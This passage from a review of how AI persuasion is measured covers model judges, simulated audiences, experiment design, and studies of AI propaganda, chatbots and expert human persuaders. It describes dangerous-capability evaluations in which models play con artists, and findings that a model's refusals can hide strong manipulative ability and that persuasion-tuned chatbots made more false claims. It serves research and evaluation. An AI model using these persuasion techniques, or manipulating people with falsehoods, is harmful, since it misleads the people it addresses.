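Despite these faults, the Zurich experiment is a reason not to treat ratings as an upper limit on persuasive effect. The COVID-19 messages did worse than their ratings suggested and the forum accounts apparently did better, so always marking ratings down won't correct the error.

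### Language models as judges and audiences

Evaluators increasingly replace the human rater with a language model. A model judge scores an argument. A simulated audience is a model that plays the target, often with an assigned personality, and reports whether the target's view has changed. Both are even cheaper than human raters, and both allow tests that would be unethical to run on people, such as attempts at fraud.

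The o1 system card included two such games. In MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist who tries to get another model to donate some of its $100. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get the other model to say a secret codeword without noticing the trick. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran versions of these and seven other published tests on the same 15 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tests measured the same ability, they should have ranked the models in roughly the same order.

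The nine tests ranked the models differently, and seven models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, and random noise explains little of the differences. The smallest models generally ranked low for persuasiveness across the tests. Among the five most advanced models, which matter most for a decision about release, the average correlation was 0.00.

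Refusals partly explain why a model can rank high on rational persuasion but low on manipulation. Claude Fable 5.1 came in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion and in the bottom two on all three of the stable manipulation tests. It refused every game of MakeMeSay, and Dementaviciute and colleagues scored each refusal as zero persuasion. In another test, models had to write misleading evidence for a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. But when it did argue for the falsehood, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A model with a low score can therefore still have a strong ability to manipulate, which anyone who got around its refusals could use. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately from success for this reason.

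Simulated readers may not respond as people do. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* with 3,016 pairs of ChangeMyView replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta, the forum's mark for a reply that changed someone's mind. Eight models played the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed their mind. They were right between 54% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were more likely to award a delta to replies that brought in something new, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals.

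The model judges agreed with one another much more than any of them agreed with people. Evaluators often check one model judge against another, but their agreement is weak evidence that either is right if both make the same mistakes.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each subject. Six models then simulated each participant from a profile of their demographics and personality. The simulated participants changed their opinions more often than the real ones did, but by smaller amounts. The models' rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no relation to the participants' rankings, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. These correlations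 are weaker evidence against the models than they appear, because the participants also disagreed with one another about the comments, and no judge can match everybody. Five of the six models got the average final opinion roughly right when the researchers told them each person's actual starting opinion, but all six failed when they had to guess the starting opinion.

Better simulations may be possible. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that ordinary simulated targets scored 64 on how closely their belief changes during a conversation matched people's, against 80 for a human reference. A purpose-built simulator, which keeps an explicit record of what the target believes and updates it after each message, scored 81. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a model judge was good at separating ChangeMyView replies that had earned a delta from those that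 had not. A judge can do well on this task and still fail on the similar one used by Chen, Chen and Li, who compared two replies to the same post, so that spotting which posters were easy to persuade could not help the models.

### Checking a judge against changed minds

When evaluators say that they have validated a model judge, it is worth asking what they compared it with. The judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed with the majority of human raters 72% of the time, in a study with 288 participants. That is a respectable result, but it shows only that the judge can imitate ratings. Suppose that human ratings pick the more effective of two messages 58% of the time, as in O'Keefe's review, and that the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters'. The judge then picks the more effective message when both are right, or when both are wrong and the errors cancel out:

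0.72 × 0.58 + 0.28 × 0.42 ≈ 0.54

A judge that agrees with people nearly three quarters of the time might do only slightly better than chance at identifying which text changes more minds.

Human experts may not be a reliable standard for judging persuasiveness either. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of AI legal arguments and chose the one in each pair that they thought was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected from guessing. A model that always agreed with one graduate would therefore have disagreed with the other on 80 pairs.

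To check whether ratings predict persuasion, an evaluator should compare messages, as O'Keefe recommends. The evaluator takes a few dozen texts of the kind being tested and records the average score that raters or the model judge give each one. Other people are then randomly assigned to read one text or none, and the evaluator measures their attitudes. If texts with higher scores tend to have larger effects, the scores can be used to rank similar texts in future with little effort. The evaluator should repeat the check when the subject, audience or model changes much, since a judge whose scores predict the effects of vaccine leaflets may not predict those of political propaganda. Even when the scores rank texts correctly, the top-ranked text may still change nobody's mind, so a control group is needed to find out whether it does.

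## Testing whether a written message changes minds

To measure whether a post or an article changes minds, a researcher randomly chooses who reads it, then compares the opinions of readers and non-readers. Most of the effort goes into ruling out explanations for the difference other than the message.

### Designing the experiment

Random assignment is necessary because people choose what they read. If a researcher surveyed visitors to a propaganda site and found that most agreed with it, many could have agreed before they visited. Assigning readers at random solves this problem, but dropouts can reintroduce it. If an article annoys its opponents so much that they abandon the survey, the remaining readers will look more favourable even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers should therefore report how many people left each group.

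The control group can read either nothing or an unrelated text. An unrelated text is usually better because both groups then spend similar time and effort, and participants find it harder to guess which answers matter to the researcher. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai and colleagues gave their control group texts on subjects such as the history of skiing.

Many researchers also ask people for their opinions before they read the message. Most of the variation in people's answers existed before they read anything, and a researcher who knows the earlier answers can subtract it. If the correlation between the two sets of answers is r, the experiment needs only about 1 − r² times as many people. If r is 0.9, that is 0.19, so 190 people give as precise a result as 1,000 would without the earlier question. But some people will repeat their first answer to seem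 consistent, which hides a real effect.

Asking people for their opinion before they read a message doesn't replace a control group, so the 9.74-point rise in the AI-label experiment by Gallegos and colleagues can't be read as the effect of the messages.

Comparing AI text with human writing shows what a model adds to what propagandists can already do. The result depends on which human text is used, which could be real propaganda, the work of paid volunteers or a professional's best effort. The texts should also cover the same subject. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a state-backed website, compared articles from before and after the site adopted AI. The site had also changed its mix of topics, so the study used only articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

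An evaluator who tests one message on one issue learns little about how persuasive a model is, and could easily mistake one unusually persuasive message for evidence of a dangerous model. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 720 messages by 24 models on ten issues and found an average effect of 5.77 percentage points. Effects varied more between individual messages (a standard deviation of 3.42 points) and between issues (2.32 points) than between models (0.98 points, after adjusting for model size).

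Finally, researchers should register their plan publicly before they collect data. A researcher who checks five subgroups for an effect that doesn't exist, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵). If the researcher reports only that subgroup, the false alarm will look like a discovery. Registration lets readers see which tests the researcher had planned, so they can treat the results of any unplanned analysis, which is still allowed, as suggestions.

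### Participants who want to please the researcher

Participants may work out what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Persuasion experiments seem especially vulnerable because someone who has just read an argument for a smoking ban and is then asked about smoking bans can guess which answer would count as a success.

*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) describes how researchers try to hide their aims from participants. One researcher told participants in a study of racial attitudes that it was about "people and places in the news". To see whether this is necessary, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five published political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. On average, this made no difference to the results. Even paying people to answer as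 the researchers expected changed the results only in some cases.

A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), reports the researcher Sood's view that demand effects are absent because participants aren't paying attention. But someone who skims past the hypothesis will probably skim the persuasive message too, in which case the experiment understates how the message would affect a careful reader.

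de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately changed what participants believed about the researchers' aims, to see how far answers would move. Across 11 standard tasks, the limits they estimated averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and they concluded that typical demand effects are probably modest. For a test of a single message, a modest effect could still matter. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, 0.13 standard deviations is about 3 points, which is as large as many of the effects that such tests find. An ordinary experiment gives much weaker hints than these researchers did, however. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the evidence and conclude that good design is normally enough.

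Researchers can also look for people who tend to give flattering answers. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 American election, 73% of participants guessed that the study concerned online creators' influence on political attitudes. Official turnout records showed that 28% of participants had falsely claimed to have voted. The effects on political opinions were nearly the same for these people as for those who had told the truth, which is hard to explain if participants were inventing opinions to please the researchers.

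Demand effects also matter less when a researcher compares two messages that argue for the same thing, because both groups get the same hint.

### From credibility to agreement

The GPT-2 experiments of 2019 mainly measured how credible readers found generated news. In a later propaganda experiment, Goldstein and colleagues measured whether readers came to agree with what the articles claimed, and compared a model's articles with real covert propaganda.

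Goldstein and colleagues started with six articles that journalists or investigators had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Russia or Iran. They summarized each article's main point in one sentence. Several of the six claims were false or debatable. One was that most American drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians, and another was that Saudi Arabia committed to help fund the wall on the Mexican border. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from the original article that made the main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate, and had it write three new articles.

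In December 2021, 8,221 American adults took part. Each person first said how far they agreed with four of the six claims, chosen at random, without reading an article about them. These answers served as the control. The person then read articles on the other two claims, some by GPT-3 and some by the original propagandists, and said how far they agreed with each claim.

| What people had read | Agreed with the claim | Effect (percentage points) | Effect compared with the original's |
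|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% | | |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 | 100% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% | 19.1 | 83% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 | 92% |
| GPT-3, with a better-written prompt | 46.4% | 22.0 | 96% |
| GPT-3, better prompt, best article on each topic | 52.7% | 28.3 | 123% |

A message's effect is the percentage of its readers who agree minus the percentage of the control group who agree. GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 43.5 − 24.4 = 19.1 points and the originals by 47.4 − 24.4 = 23.0 points, so GPT-3 had 19.1 ÷ 23.0 = 83% of the originals' effect. Dividing 43.5 by 47.4 instead would give 92%, which overstates GPT-3's relative effect because both figures include the roughly one quarter of people who would have agreed without reading anything.

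The original propaganda nearly doubled agreement, even though only 38.7% of readers found it trustworthy. GPT-3's articles did at least as well on trustworthiness and writing quality. A researcher with only these ratings would have learned that GPT-3 could match the originals, but not that either could raise agreement by around 20 points.

### What the propaganda experiment leaves open

The psychologist Tom Stafford reviewed the study in the newsletter *Reasonable People* soon after it appeared. He praised its registered plan and open data and was 90% sure that repeating the experiment would give the same result, but he did not think the result showed persuasion.

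Stafford's main worry was that the control group read nothing, while everyone else read an article that stated a claim and then said whether they agreed with it. Participants with no strong view might have treated what they had just read as some reason to agree. Stafford also suspected that participants cared little about the issues. They clicked through the text and marked a five-point scale, and nobody knows whether they would have bet money on their answers or changed their vote.

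The design can address these objections as they apply to the comparison between GPT-3 and the human propagandists. Both groups read an article that made a claim, answered the same question afterwards, and were equally free not to care. Suppose that simply reading the claim adds 10 points to agreement in both groups. The effects of the articles themselves would then be 9.1 points for GPT-3 and 13.0 for the original propaganda. GPT-3 would have 70% of the original's effect instead of 83%, but the gap would still be 3.9 points.

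The 19.1 points are more open to doubt. Attention checks, and the exclusion of anyone who finished in under three minutes, show that participants were paying attention but not that they cared. Giving the control group an unrelated article would have made the groups' effort more equal, but the control group still would not have seen the claim. To address this, the researchers could have added a group that read only the claim, attributed to a news site. Comparing that group with those who read the full article would show what the rest of the article contributed. The researchers could also have asked about something the article implied but didn't state, such as whether the United States should stop its drone strikes.

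Agreeing with a claim because an article said so may still count as part of the effect. People learn most of what they know about foreign affairs this way, and a propagandist who gets readers to accept a false report about Syria has achieved something if the belief outlasts the survey. The experiment didn't test whether it does.

Stafford's objection to the last row of the table is decisive, though. The researchers used their results to pick the best of three articles on each topic, then reported those same results. Suppose three articles are equally persuasive and chance typically shifts each measured effect by 3 points. The highest measured effect will then be about 2.5 points too high on average. Choosing the best article with half of the readers and measuring its effect on the other half would fix this. Stafford notes that the study's main claims do not depend on this comparison.

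### Policies on which people already have opinions

Bai and colleagues note that people may view a message more favourably without changing their attitudes. In three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022, they therefore measured participants' support for policies, from 0 to 100, before and after reading a message of around 200 words by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The human-written messages used for comparison came from ordinary people, who knew that the most persuasive writer would win $100.

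Compared with an unrelated text, the AI messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.62 points, for a ban on assault weapons by 1.81 points, and for a mix of four other policies, such as a carbon tax, by 3.15 points. The human messages raised support by 3.36 points on smoking and 2.35 points on assault weapons. These effects were not significantly different from those of the AI messages.

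These effects are much smaller than Goldstein's 19 points, but the two experiments measured different things. Goldstein and colleagues counted how many people agreed with a claim, so someone who moves only from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" adds one to the count. Their claims were also mostly about events that few Americans had followed, whereas most Americans have heard the arguments about guns many times. An evaluator who quotes an effect size should always say what the experiment tested.

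The assault weapons experiment also shows that messages can pass as human-written and still have little effect on people's views. Of the people who read an AI message, 94.4% thought a human had written it, almost the same share as for the human messages (94.7%), but the AI messages moved support by less than 2 points.

Bai and colleagues also asked 300 people to each read five of the AI messages on a policy and choose the one most likely to persuade. The chosen messages did about 0.9 points better than messages picked at random, a difference that just missed statistical significance. This fits the poor record of people who try to predict persuasion. Both the AI and the human messages worked better on strong Democrats than on strong Republicans, as one would expect for a smoking ban and a gun ban. A message can therefore have a positive average effect even if it mostly moved people who already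 leaned its way.

Since the human writers were amateurs, the experiments don't show that these models could match a professional campaigner.

### Larger models and single messages

If larger models were much more persuasive, evidence about GPT-3 would soon be out of date. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether they are in spring 2024 with 25,982 Americans. Most read a single message by one of 24 models, which ranged in size from 70 million parameters to the largest commercial models of the time. Some read a human-written message instead, and the control group read nothing.

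Larger models were more persuasive, but each further gain took a much bigger increase in size. In the planned analysis, persuasive effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of model size, so a tenfold increase in size adds 1.26 × ln(10) ≈ 2.9 points. Gaining 2.9 points over a model with 7 billion parameters would take an extra 63 billion parameters, and gaining another 2.9 points would take 630 billion more.

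In an unplanned analysis, a curve that flattens faster fitted the data better. The researchers assumed that the largest model in the study had 300 billion parameters, and this curve implies that a model ten times that size would gain less than 1 point. A different curve, which fitted somewhat worse, implies that much larger models might gain as much as 5 points. The data could not show which curve was right, because they included only two models at the top of the range and nobody outside the companies knew the real size of either.

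The researchers also checked whether each message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that often failed these checks had no persuasive effect. Once the researchers accounted for the checks, model size no longer predicted persuasion. Larger models may therefore have done better mainly because they wrote usable messages more reliably. The best models already passed every time, so they could not become more persuasive by improving on these checks. None of the 24 models significantly outperformed the human-written messages, which earlier research had found persuasive.

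The diminishing returns were found with messages of about 200 words, written by models that knew nothing about the reader and had no training in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues say that such training could raise the ceiling on persuasiveness, and that conversation might bring out abilities that a short text cannot. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. The study gives a good reason not to assume that a more capable model writes more persuasive posts, but it is not a substitute for testing the new model.

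The sizes of these effects also depend partly on the choice of issues. Hackenburg and colleagues picked issues on which earlier research had shown that people could change their minds. Gallegos and colleagues likewise chose policies on which few people held firm views, because labels can make a difference only if the message itself has an effect. Both choices make sense for comparing models or labels, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that the average effect would be the same for a subject like abortion.

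### Changing the apparent author

Experiments can vary the label on a message to test whether its apparent authorship affects how persuasive it is. Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. This comparison is slightly weaker because 31% of people who saw no label already guessed that an AI had written the message, so the label changed only some readers' beliefs about who wrote it. The label also described an "expert AI model", and a plainer or more sceptical description might have reduced the message's persuasiveness more.

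*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) shows the separation even more clearly. The researchers gave 3,861 British adults an article about a universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a statement at the end that ChatGPT had produced it. Participants were recruited from randomly chosen addresses, so they were more representative than the online volunteers in most such studies.

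The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale and slightly lowered people's interest in learning more about the policy. It had no significant effect on support for the policy (an estimated change of −0.022 on a five-point scale). Someone testing only believability would have concluded that the label weakened the article, but the measure of attitudes showed no sign of this. However, everyone read an article, so the experiment can't show whether the article persuaded anyone, or whether there was any persuasion for the label to reduce.

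*Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes a similar result in an experiment on advice. People considered the adviser less competent when they learned that it was an AI, but were just as willing to use the advice.

Labels on pictures seem to work differently from labels on text. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on social media posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A plausible explanation is that a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded that event, whereas the quality of an argument about student-athletes' pay doesn't depend on who wrote it. The finding by Gallegos and colleagues should therefore not be extended to fake photographs.

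### Sample size and null results

A study that finds no significant effect may have found that the message doesn't work, or may have had too few participants to tell. For a yes or no question on which opinion is split about evenly, there is a simple rule for the number of people needed:

people per group ≈ 4 ÷ (difference to detect)²

The difference is written as a fraction, so 5 percentage points is 0.05. The rule comes from the random error in comparing two groups. With n people in each group, the difference between their percentages has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of √(0.5 ÷ n). Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% risk of finding one when there is none. The difference must then be about 2.8 times the standard error. Solving for n gives 3.92 ÷ difference², which rounds to the rule above.

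| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 400 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 10,000 |
| 1 point | 40,000 |

A researcher needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. This makes elections hard to study, because a shift of 1 point can decide the winner but is far too small for most experiments to detect.

Finer scales and a question before the message reduce the numbers a great deal. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that about 500 people per label would be enough to detect a difference of 3 points on their 0 to 100 scale, compared with roughly 4,400 per group for a yes or no question. (The two kinds of points aren't directly comparable.)

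Suppose an evaluator tests a new model's propaganda on 400 readers and a control group of 400. Afterward, 52% of the readers agree with the propaganda's position, compared with 50% of the control group. The difference isn't statistically significant, so the evaluator reports that the model has no persuasive effect. But the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −5 to +9 percentage points, so the true effect could be larger than most that researchers have measured for single messages on policy. If the evaluator had tested 40,000 people per group and found no difference, the interval would run from about −0.7 to +0.7 points, and the claim of no effect would be fair for most purposes.

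A null result is therefore useful for its interval. Gallegos and colleagues' interval for the AI label against no label excludes a loss of more than about 2 points. Their comparison of the AI label with the human label is less conclusive. The AI label did 1.04 points worse, with an interval from 2.89 points worse to 0.80 better, so a real penalty of 2 points would fit the data well. In an early version of the paper, they argued that any effect too small for them to detect would be too small to be a main reason for requiring labels. The version published in 2026 adds that small effects may matter across large populations.

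The same caution applies to comparisons between two kinds of AI message. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but that tailoring them to the individual reader brought no significant further gain. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with critics who warned against concluding that personalisation doesn't work, and pointed out that they had tested one model with one style of prompt. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were "not clearly more persuasive" than a generic one. Two null results are stronger evidence than one, but any gain from tailoring is probably smaller than the effect of the message itself, so detecting it takes a much larger sample.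 An evaluator should decide before the test what size of effect would matter, recruit enough people to detect it, and publish the confidence interval whatever the result.

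## Testing whether a conversation changes minds

Someone talking with a chatbot has agreed to the conversation, can raise objections, and gets replies within seconds. The exchange usually lasts several minutes. A post offers no such back-and-forth, and readers may only glance at it. Evidence about one form therefore doesn't automatically hold for the other. A single message may fail because it doesn't address the reader's actual doubt. A chatbot may succeed partly because a researcher is paying the participant to stay in the conversation.

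The experiments work like those on written messages, except that the control group often chats with a model about something harmless. The model writes different words for every participant, so evaluators have no single message to inspect afterwards. They should keep the transcripts and report how long people talked and how many left early.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest such study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

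Some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of talking with it. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and a conversation with it moved them 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.60. Conversation was therefore about one and a half times as persuasive as the message. But a nine-minute conversation contains much more text than a 200-word message, so the gain may come from the extra arguments rather than the chance to answer objections. A third group that read the model's side of somebody else's conversation would help separate these two explanations.

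Argyle and colleagues had found no such gain in 2024. In their experiments on immigration and school teaching, a six-turn conversation with GPT-4 was about as persuasive as one generic message, and they had enough participants to detect a difference of 2 points. The conversations and the messages made largely the same arguments. Another version used motivational interviewing, in which GPT-4 offered no new information and encouraged people to explore their own doubts. This version often had the weakest effect. These results are consistent with the larger study's if conversation persuades mainly by giving people more to consider.

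Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also measured how much various changes to the chatbot would add to its effect.

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Newer GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of older (August 2024) | 3.50 |
| Selecting the most promising reply, open models | 2.32 |
| Selecting the most promising reply, commercial models | 0.63 |
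| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so the 3.50-point difference between them must come mostly from how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training on large amounts of text. The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With this method, a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. An evaluator who tests only the largest commercial models could therefore miss a persuasive system that runs on cheap hardware.

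Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies. Two techniques with a good reputation among political scientists, appealing to the listener's own moral values and "deep canvassing" (which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories), did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. That result may apply only to chatbots, since people may not value sympathy from a machine.

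The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the best options. They picked the combination using data from some participants and measured its effect on others, which avoids the error in the figure for GPT-3's best propaganda articles. The combination moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

The gains came with a loss of accuracy. Across the study, fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, guesses that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

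The false claims may be a by-product of this pressure rather than the reason for the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims make a model more persuasive.

### Changing opinions of presidential candidates

People usually have firmer opinions about a presidential candidate than about a policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for candidates in three national elections. About two months before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale,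 and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. Waldron writes that the 3.9-point shift is roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

Chatbots were more persuasive in Canada and Poland, where they moved opposition voters by about 10 points. In a smaller American experiment on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, they moved opinions by roughly 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*. The effect may have been much larger than on Trump and Harris because few Americans had spent years arguing about psychedelics.

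A shift in preference may not change a vote. Someone whose preference for Trump over Harris falls from 100 to 96 will presumably still vote for Trump. In the published reviews of Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, one referee asked for an analysis of people who crossed the midpoint of the scale. According to the final paper's supplement, the share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.13 percentage points after conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share for Trump rose by 1.41 points after conversations with the pro-Trump chatbot.

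The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. In Canada, people who talked with a chatbot supporting Mark Carney were 8.43 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked with one supporting Pierre Poilievre. But among those who talked with the pro-Carney chatbot, Carney's share rose by only 4.99 points. The larger figure presumably includes support he lost among those who talked with the pro-Poilievre chatbot. It is the right figure for a contest between two chatbots, but it overstates what one campaign would gain by using a chatbot when its rival doesn't.

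Lin and colleagues also told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, this instruction cut the rise in stated votes for Poilievre from 7.20 to 2.46 points. It made no significant difference to stated votes for Carney or for either Polish candidate, so on this measure the evidence that facts matter is mixed. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told the models to stick to facts.

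In both the Science and the Nature experiments, the researchers told every participant that their partner was an AI, so the effects cannot depend on participants mistaking the chatbot for a human.

### Comparing chatbots with campaign advertisements

A campaign considering a chatbot will want to know whether it persuades people better than an advertisement. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants.

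Conversations about tuition raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, where the models in the first experiment argued against an increase, conversations raised opposition by 13.6 points, compared with about 5.9 for the video advertisement. The 5.9 figure is less reliable. A technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues took the figure from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. That study had found no significant difference between an older chatbot and human advertisements.

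These effects count people who crossed into support, while the British figures are average movements on a 0 to 100 scale, so the much larger numbers here do not necessarily mean more persuasion. The comparison with advertisements also involves a difference in format, not just a difference between AI and people. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words and could answer questions. A human campaigner with the same time and chance to reply might also have beaten the videos.

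In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The instruction to use facts and evidence, which had worked best with earlier models in Britain, gave no overall advantage. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. Someone who tested GPT-5 only with this instruction would have measured about half the effect it could have. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless unless the evaluator has tried several ways of instructing it.

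### AI against expert human persuaders

To find out whether AI persuades better than people, researchers have to give both the same task. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this with British participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions, then had a typed conversation with a randomly assigned human or AI persuader, without learning which it was. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

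The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the top performers from a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change opinions, 56 debaters, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions everyone would argue, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

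| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI's effect was about 13 points, the sum of the two figures in any row. AI was ahead on all ten issues. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

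For a second study, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could talk with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's view, and check what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect rose by only about 1 point, to 9.7 points, and that increase could have been chance. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

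The result is hard to attribute to lazy or untrained opponents, but the setting favoured AI in one respect. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues needed these rules to keep them from using AI, but a real organisation could give its staff a file of ready-made answers.

### A more human chatbot that persuaded less

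In the same experiments, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, the researchers added a version that waited about as long as a debater and wrote messages of about the same length.

| | Unconstrained AI | Constrained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 |
| Delay before a reply | under 1 second | 92 seconds |
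| Factual claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 |
| Rated human-likeness | | 7.5 points higher |
| Persuasive effect | | 4.2 points lower |

The constrained AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way. Conversations with both versions of the AI lasted about the same number of turns, so people hadn't lost patience with the slower one. But they rated the slower version about 12 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much it taught them.

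This result directly shows that seeming human and changing minds are separate abilities. An evaluator who judged the two versions' persuasiveness by how human they seemed would have wrongly ranked the constrained one higher. A test of whether people mistake a chatbot for a person could even reward a developer for making it less persuasive.

The constraint changed the length, speed and content of the messages together, so the experiment doesn't show that seeming human makes a chatbot less persuasive. Perhaps the more human manner helped slightly, but the loss of two thirds of the claims outweighed that benefit. To measure the effect of a human manner alone, a researcher would have to vary the style while keeping the claims, length and timing the same.

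### The number of claims

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think AI is more persuasive mainly because it fits more claims into a conversation. They use "claim density" to mean the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation. "Crime fell by 10% last year" counts as one, whether true or false, but "we all deserve to feel safe" does not.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, AI and people no longer differed significantly in persuasiveness. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which makes it less likely that length alone persuaded people.

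The 89% describes differences between group averages, not why one person changes their mind and another doesn't. Each extra claim also seems to add less as the number of claims grows. In the earlier Science experiments, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. At that rate, removing about 25 claims, as the constraint did, would reduce persuasion by 7.5 points, but the measured drop was 4.2. This is only a rough check because the studies used different models, but it fits the researchers' finding that the relationship flattens at higher numbers of claims.

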